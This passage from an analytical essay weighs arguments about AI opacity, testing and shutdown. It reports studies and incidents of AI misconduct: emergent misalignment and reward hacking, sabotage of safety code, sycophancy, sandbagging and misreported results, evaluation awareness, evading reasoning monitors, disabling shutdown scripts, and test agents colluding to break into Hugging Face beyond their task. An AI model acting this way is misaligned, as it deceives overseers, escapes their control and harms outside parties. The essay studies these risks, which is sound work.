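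Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that there will be some theory than that it will be useful. So far, theorists have mostly explained regularities that experimenters had already found. The clearest practical success is carrying settings from small networks to large ones, and engineers could have worked out much of that by experiment or with very simple models. Most of what needs explaining may also be in the training text rather than the training process, and Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has found a simple way to characterise that text.

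### Is a network a white box?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that neural networks are white boxes, because people can read and change every weight. This is an important advantage, since no employer can pause an employee's brain, replace the idea of Texas with the idea of California and see what the employee says next. All the experiments above depended on this kind of access, and Simon and colleagues say few fast-moving sciences offer as much freedom to measure.

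Access still doesn't guarantee understanding, even of a very short program. Consider one that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A programmer can write this in a few lines and see everything the computer does, but nobody has proved that every starting number leads to 1. Complete access to a network with hundreds of billions of weights can easily leave open how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

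Both sides can be right about the word, because nothing in a network is locked away but people can't follow most of what it does. Their real disagreement is about how much control people can get from access without understanding. They can get some. Developers can change a model's behaviour with gradient descent without knowing what each weight is for, and they can detect harmful requests with a linear probe without knowing how the model represents them. In both cases, though, they can recognise what they want to encourage or detect. A concealed aim is harder to control, because developers have to find it before they can train against it.

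### Would another design be easier to read?

Some critics of current AI, including Yudkowsky, complain that it consists of giant inscrutable matrices and imply that researchers should look for something more legible. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) replies that there is probably nothing better to find. Animals became intelligent by connecting huge numbers of simple units. Programmers who tried to do without such networks spent decades on specialised systems, which neural networks then overtook. Matrices are also relatively convenient to study compared with other such networks. In a brain, cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a connection between them can be a major undertaking.

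1a3orn also argues that the difficulty comes mainly from what the network has learned. People write about everything that exists and a lot that doesn't, so any system that predicts their writing as well as a transformer does will be complicated inside. This is the best part of the argument, but it fits badly with the essay's other main point, that inscrutability is a fact about people's minds, not the matrices. The essay compares transformers to the movements of the planets, which seemed mysterious until Johannes Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's tables. Kepler succeeded because the planets follow a few simple rules, and if 1a3orn is right about language, nobody should expect a language model to do the same.

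People don't need to read everything in a system. Its facts about car tyres, for example, could stay unreadable if people could read the part that ranks outcomes and chooses between them. This seems to be the more reasonable version of what the critics want. No one has built a system that is readable in this way and has abilities close to a modern transformer's, and it isn't clear that anyone could.

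Researchers have made transformers easier to read on a small scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model with five layers and vectors of 256 numbers, trained on simple stories. Its neurons specialise in features such as sentence patterns and the states of characters. The model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. By comparison, the largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and vectors 24 times as long. The researchers think they know how to scale the design up, but until someone does, it shows only that a weak model can be fairly easy to read.

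Designs can become less legible. If looping does let Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down, companies are already choosing between designs that differ in how much of the reasoning people can read. A model that reasons mostly in text may be the most legible capable design available, but OpenAI's experience suggests that the push for efficiency and models' growing ability both make that design harder to keep.

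### How much reading would be enough

Refuting step 6 would defeat the argument from opacity, and people could do that without understanding a whole network. Step 6 is the claim that developers will not reliably detect and repair unintended aims before a system becomes powerful. To refute it, developers would need a method that finds nearly all such aims, even when nobody knows what they are and the model is trying to hide them. They would also need a way to remove those aims and confirm that they were gone.

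Nanda would settle for less. Wiblin, summarising an interview with him, writes that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they combine it with other techniques. If a dangerous aim shows itself through one concept at one moment, and the two percentages multiply, the chance of catching it would be 81%. The table shows how much a clean result would then lower the chance that a model has a dangerous aim, assuming that chance was 10% before the audit and the tool never gives false alarms.

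| Chance that the tool catches a dangerous aim | Chance that a model with a clean result still has one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 81% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A tool of the kind Nanda describes would cut the risk to about a fifth of what it was. That is well worth having, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a single failure could be fatal. Repeating the audit might not help much, because the tool could miss the same problem every time, and every copy of a model has the same weights.

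No one can yet say which row describes today's methods. Lindsey and colleagues got useful insight from a quarter of prompts, but that doesn't measure how many dangerous aims an audit would catch. In 2025 they called the remaining gaps in understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful AI could be controlled. Gurnee and colleagues made a real advance on this when they used the Jacobian lens to detect two planted problems on ordinary prompts, but they knew which words to count.

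Blind audits would give a better measurement. One group would plant aims in many models, training some of them to evade the auditors' tools, and another group would search for those aims without being told which models were clean. Researchers could then publish the proportion missed and track whether it fell as models grew more capable. A low miss rate on models near the frontier would be a strong reason to reject step 6. Present methods are far from that standard, and the decline in written reasoning means that progress in reading activations has to replace lost information as well as add more.

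## Can outside testing replace understanding?

Developers might not need to read a network's aims if they could test its behaviour thoroughly enough. Regulators approve medicines on that basis, including some whose mechanism is unknown. In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get the drug or a placebo, so a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the drug, however it works.

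A trial can even correct people who think they understand how a treatment works. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a large American trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs had died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. The doctors had understood part of the mechanism and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Given that result, one could reasonably prefer good tests of an AI system to a partial reading of its weights.

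### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of tasks, and its failures are independent. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, a tester looks for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

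| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate could be zero in every row, but the tests can't prove it. Drug trials have the same limit. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in a thousand, which is why doctors keep reporting side effects after a drug is approved. Such a risk may be acceptable for a drug, or for a chatbot that gives 300,000 bad recipes in a billion answers, but not for a system that could do irreversible damage with a single action.

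Engineers ran into this problem with the software that flies aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

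Repairing each fault as it appears has limited benefit, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones take longer and longer to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about reliability. OpenAI's success in patching each generation of its models, which Barnett and colleagues cite, is therefore evidence mainly about frequent faults.

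Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run many copies at once, much faster than the public would use them. At a million tests an hour, it could run three billion in 125 days. But a program would have to grade the answers, and if it overlooked the rare failure that mattered, the company would still get a clean record. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch, each involving further training, so the test record for one version didn't strictly apply to the next.

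### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Testers also have to think of the right tests, and training can produce faults that nobody thought to look for. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security hole that no comment mentioned. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

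The researchers did not expect the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and it said that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. A version based on the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They chose the questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers, so the percentages don't measure how often such a model would do harm in ordinary use.

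Betley and colleagues trained other models for comparison to find the cause. A model trained on secure code didn't develop the problem, so programming practice alone wasn't responsible. The problem also didn't appear in a model trained to comply with harmful requests, or in one trained on the same insecure code in conversations where users had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers mattered more than their content. Giving people dangerous code suggests malice when it's done secretly, but not when they asked for it for a lesson.

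Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment when the training data contains no code. Researchers instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue about 15,000 sequences of numbers. It often chose numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. The trained GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers, most often when the format of a question resembled the training data.

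This dependence on format could easily mislead a tester. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of program code, some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a certain word appeared in the prompt. A tester who didn't know the word could run any number of ordinary prompts without finding anything wrong. Testing a small model first wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the fault was nearly absent in weaker models.

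Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used sparse autoencoders to find features that training on tasks such as insecure code had strengthened. Artificially strengthening one of these features, which they call the "toxic persona", pushed the original model towards misalignment more than strengthening any of the others. This feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text and, among jailbreaks, on those that tell a model to play a different character.

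This suggests that GPT-4o had already learned from its training text what malicious characters are like, and that a small change making it act more like one would have lowered the loss on all 6,000 examples at once. The same change would also have affected conversations unrelated to code, such as those about husbands. Wang and colleagues found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the problem, and that a little further training on good examples reduced it, even if those examples came from a different field. Other researchers reduced it by suppressing the internal patterns responsible.

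Learning to cheat can also make a model misbehave more broadly. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models that had learned to cheat on harmless tasks became more broadly misaligned. Anthropic reported a similar result that year, using programming exercises from the training of its real products. A model that had read about ways to cheat on these exercises learned to do so, and then also tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated but largely stopped misbehaving elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding about training examples in which users asked for insecure code.

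Defenders of the argument from opacity predicted surprises like these. Betley and colleagues write that their first results surprised even researchers in the field, and they want a science that can predict when training will have such effects. Critics can reply that the first report came out in February 2025, and that by June OpenAI's researchers had found features behind the fault and ways to reduce it. They did this by experimenting on a system that nobody fully understands, as critics had said researchers would.

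The critics' evidence is good, but it comes from a fault that was easy to notice because the model talked openly about enslaving people. The evidence also doesn't support relying on outside tests alone, since Wang and colleagues explained the fault by examining the model's internal activity.

### An update that flattered people

OpenAI missed an unexpected fault in a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together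 the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The update had passed its tests. Scores on the company's standard question sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company trusted the figures over the testers. The user trial was a poor way to catch flattery because it measured whether people were pleased, and training had rewarded the model for pleasing them.

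OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the release, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Trial and error works well for this kind of failure, because people could see it and the company could reverse it. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good. It also concedes that its tests won't catch everything and that some problems will be discovered only through real use.

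Testing has stopped at least one major release. In 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. The company caught these faults because it was looking for them and the model displayed them during testing, which a more careful model might not have done.

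### When the model recognises the test

Patients in a drug trial know they are in one, so researchers don't tell them whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. Testing an AI system is harder because the system itself, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It undermines the 3/n calculation, which requires a model to behave in tests as it does in use.

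An early warning about outside testing came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes threatened blackmail after researchers switched off its internal patterns for being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a simpler experiment that needs no access to the internals, giving two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one task.

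The same model's results had almost persuaded peralice that Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. Across a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next-best model about 30%. Some of the cases that the grading program had marked as cheating looked like grading errors until closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

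Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable real programming work from anonymised records. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

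All six models did worse in the test than in similar real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen think the models did worse because they tried to do what they thought the test rewarded and often guessed wrong. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models are a small sample and that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

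Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is, but it is more dangerous when it makes a model look better. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, recognises 83.7% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,630 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they leave open a failure rate of 0.18%, six times the bound if all 10,000 counted. The possible failure rate could be even higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

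Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that an experimental model mentioned being tested more often as its training went on. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to search a model's internal activity for signs that it thinks it is in a test, and an AI judge rates from 1 to 10 how clearly those signs connect to something the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of audit transcripts rated 6 or higher was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

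cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether this recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because the same 43% could mean that a model hides its faults during tests or that it merely tries harder. Anthropic could find out more by switching off the relevant patterns, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and comparing the results. But anyone who does that is relying on internal access again. Outside tests can't establish on their own that the model took them for real use.

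A low score on a test of dangerous skills may also be misleading, because a model can do badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises a 2026 report in which Anthropic warns of this behaviour, called sandbagging. A model might do it to improve its chances of being released or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic adds that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

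Companies are trying to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real work records. This helps, but newer models may detect a test that earlier ones did not. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results. Developers can also monitor models in actual use, but this reveals faults only after they occur.

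A more promising method is to give AI auditors a lot of computing power and have them search for faults. OpenAI's auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. A targeted search can find rare faults much faster than random sampling. But if it finds nothing, the 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the auditor chose its tests instead of sampling them from ordinary use.

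### Arguing that a system is safe enough

No single test is enough to show that a system is safe, so companies have begun to combine evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and the nuclear industry already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer rather than on critics, as it does in drug approval.

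Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should instead give a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Understanding a network's internals would strengthen that argument, but so would good containment or evidence that the system lacks a dangerous skill.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new, complex behaviour.

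Some of the guidelines address the faults described above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track how often models recognise tests, stopping work if that passes set limits. The programs that score a model shouldn't have access to its written reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records and monitor training as it happens.

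Under the guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge would answer for accidents in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. This would have helped with the flattery problem, where a few doubtful testers had no power to stop the release. But all of these managers work for OpenAI, whereas Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market, didn't work for the company that wanted to sell it. The guidelines also cover only this stage of training, not the later use or sale of the model.

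By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's good intentions during research, so it depends heavily on confining and monitoring the model. It uses several layers of protection, which are meant to stop what other layers miss. If a sandbox failed to contain one escape attempt in 1,000 and a monitor independently missed one in 1,000, only one attempt in a million would get past both.

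Butler and Finelli rejected a similar assumption about aircraft software. Engineers had hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, but no practical amount of testing could confirm this at the very low failure rates they needed. The assumption is even harder to defend for AI, because a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor.

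Outsiders are now checking part of OpenAI's argument. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining these claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training gave them no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't provoke them to try.
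- They haven't tried during internal use.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

A failure to find subversion in tests or internal use is reassuring only if the evaluators would have noticed it. Much of that reassurance depends on whether people can detect the reasoning behind an attempt, and OpenAI's own results make it harder to argue that they can. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,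 that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models. They leave open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

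## Would such a system be hard to stop?

All this testing would matter less if people could simply switch off a system that misbehaved. Step 7 of the argument from opacity is that a highly capable system with the wrong aims would resist. The fear that nobody could stop it combines three claims: a running system might resist or evade shutdown, copies of it might survive elsewhere, and the companies and governments able to stop it might choose not to.

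Opacity makes it harder to notice when a system is evading shutdown, though it doesn't cause the system to resist. It has little to do with copying, since anyone can copy a file without understanding it. Nor is it the main obstacle to a decision to stop, because governments also tolerate dangers they understand well.

### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

Suppose a system gets one point for each problem it solves and has ten problems left. If there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts on them, its expected score is five points. If it can disable the switch without losing points, its expected score is ten. The calculation is the same whether the points are for curing patients or making paperclips. To make the system leave the switch alone, its designers would have to set a penalty of more than five points for tampering.

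The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. Given six assumptions about how a system chooses, it will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of going off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doesn't dispute the proof but points out that nobody in Thornley's set-up has asked the system to stop. He compares such a system to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to.

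The system can also learn from a request to stop. In the example, it might learn that continuing has a 30% chance of causing damage worth 100 points. A system that counted the damage would expect 10 − 30, or −20 points, from continuing and would prefer to stop, but one that counted only solved problems would still expect 10 points and carry on.

Thorstad's reply therefore works for systems that care about damage or about what people want. He says defenders of the argument need to show that future systems will care so little about either that they would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning, and that this is far more extreme than imperfect obedience. He is right that the theorem doesn't show this. Step 7 depends on a severe version of step 5, the claim that a highly capable system will probably have aims its makers did not intend.

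Krakovna and Kramár tried in 2023 to show that training would tend to produce systems that avoid shutdown. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. For every set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could swap two rewards to make another that favours some lasting alternative. With nine such alternatives, the chance that the system favours shutdown falls to about one in ten. Thorstad objects that training also affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never encountered one in training. This is a good reason not to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, though the experiments with insecure code show that what a model learns can also carry over in unexpected ways.

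Designers could instead try to build systems that have no preference about how long they run. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, rewarding them for choosing at random between shorter and longer games and for playing whichever they got as well as possible. Thorstad calls the resulting loss in performance a "safety tax". If a short game offered one coin and a long one 100, an agent that chose each half the time would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would nearly always take the 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown, which researchers have begun to test.

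### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, they tested thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

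When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when they made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if that interrupted the task, and 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models' behavior resulted mostly from ambiguity about which instruction mattered more. The researchers ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save work first.

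| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the task. The clearer instructions worked in all 500 runs with o3, and with o4-mini as well. But the exact wording mattered. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well even in Google DeepMind's version of the experiment, and the DeepMind researchers don't claim that theirs would work everywhere. Gemini's reasoning text also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

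Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is poor evidence of a survival drive and better evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents. One reader replied that this misses the point, because the worry was always that a system would treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that following the task explained everything they had seen, without any general tendency to self-preservation. The two agree about what the models did. The experiment shows that the reasoning in the ten-problem example can occur in real models, and that a plain instruction could override it in the models tested.

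The results of a newer experiment are harder to attribute to ambiguous instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz put models in scenarios where another AI model faced shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. In separate tests, Google DeepMind researchers had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, but Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, said her team's prompts didn't do this. The scenarios were still staged, and a model that protected another may have been continuing the story in the way it predicted people would want.

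### Copies

Nobody can switch off a model everywhere once its weights are public. This is already true of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models, which anyone who has downloaded the weights and has enough chips can run. For a model with secret weights to become this hard to stop, a person would have to steal the weights or the model would have to copy them out itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the skills a model would need to copy itself to another machine: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of its own weights, installing them and keeping the copy running. In the institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent computers, for example, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last.

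In December 2025 the institute reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It cautioned that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen any model try without being prompted. A model would also have to use the separate skills in sequence. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time, and a failed attempt might alert someone.

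A model's size also gives some protection. At one byte per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 would be 2.8 terabytes, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than six hours. But the models in those tests are now old, and agents have since shown they can get into other companies' computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and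 Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave the three of them six days on its premises.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the behaviour earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the security faults it had found and approved a restart on 7 July. The people leading that response didn't know about the messages or didn't understand what they meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

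The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI tools with much of the detection. The company's staff later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, according to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had obtained some private data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. They also kept breaking into OpenAI's research systems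 until 19 July, and gained full control of one group of machines.

Hugging Face did not stop the attack alone. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know which one. They also quote three agents that later lost their access. Two decided to wait, and the third told other agents that the credential no longer worked.

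These agents were not fighting to survive. Some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. But the attack supports the broader idea that a system with a goal will look for access and resources that help it reach that goal. It also shows that work can continue after an agent stops, without anyone copying its weights. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget.

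Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. An Anadolu Agency report from that month says a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

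### Careless experiments or unforeseen behaviour?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the attack on reckless experiments. He says millions of programmers use similar agents every day with few problems, but OpenAI removed restrictions and ran a huge number of them behind poor barriers. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one gets far enough to win a contest. He expects more trouble of this kind if companies carry on as they are, but not a catastrophe.

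OpenAI reports that it ran these tests without the protections its customers' systems have. When it later tested a model with the standard ChatGPT set-up, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. It also says its programs for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

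If 3% of 20,000 agents would attack a system outside their task, that is 600 agents, and the better set-up, with its reduction by a factor of 100, would still leave six. Those six might never have found each other, but a single agent started the main message board.

OpenAI also did not foresee much of what the agents did. It had trained models to work in teams, and it believes they generalised from this to communicating where nobody had allowed it. During a training run that contributed to the main model, cheating became more common and training reinforced it. Many agents already had the answer that would have earned full marks, so anyone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would have expected them to stop. They continued because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found the answer.

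Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents hadn't known they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but very rarely held back. An AI model sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

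| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the grading program | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of their analysis, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

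Carelessness and unforeseen behaviour could both have contributed to the attack, since OpenAI didn't predict what its models would do and ran them without the protections that would have limited the consequences. But opacity doesn't explain why the attack went unnoticed for so long, because the agents wrote down what they were doing in words that people and monitoring programs could read. The next case may be harder to catch if written reasoning keeps getting less informative. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

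One of Newport's readers objected that companies have to test agents in long, unsupervised runs because other people will use them that way. That justifies the tests, but not running them without monitors. Newport is right about how OpenAI ran the experiment. But he is confident that the harm will stay small because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and this incident can't confirm that view.

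### Capability and power

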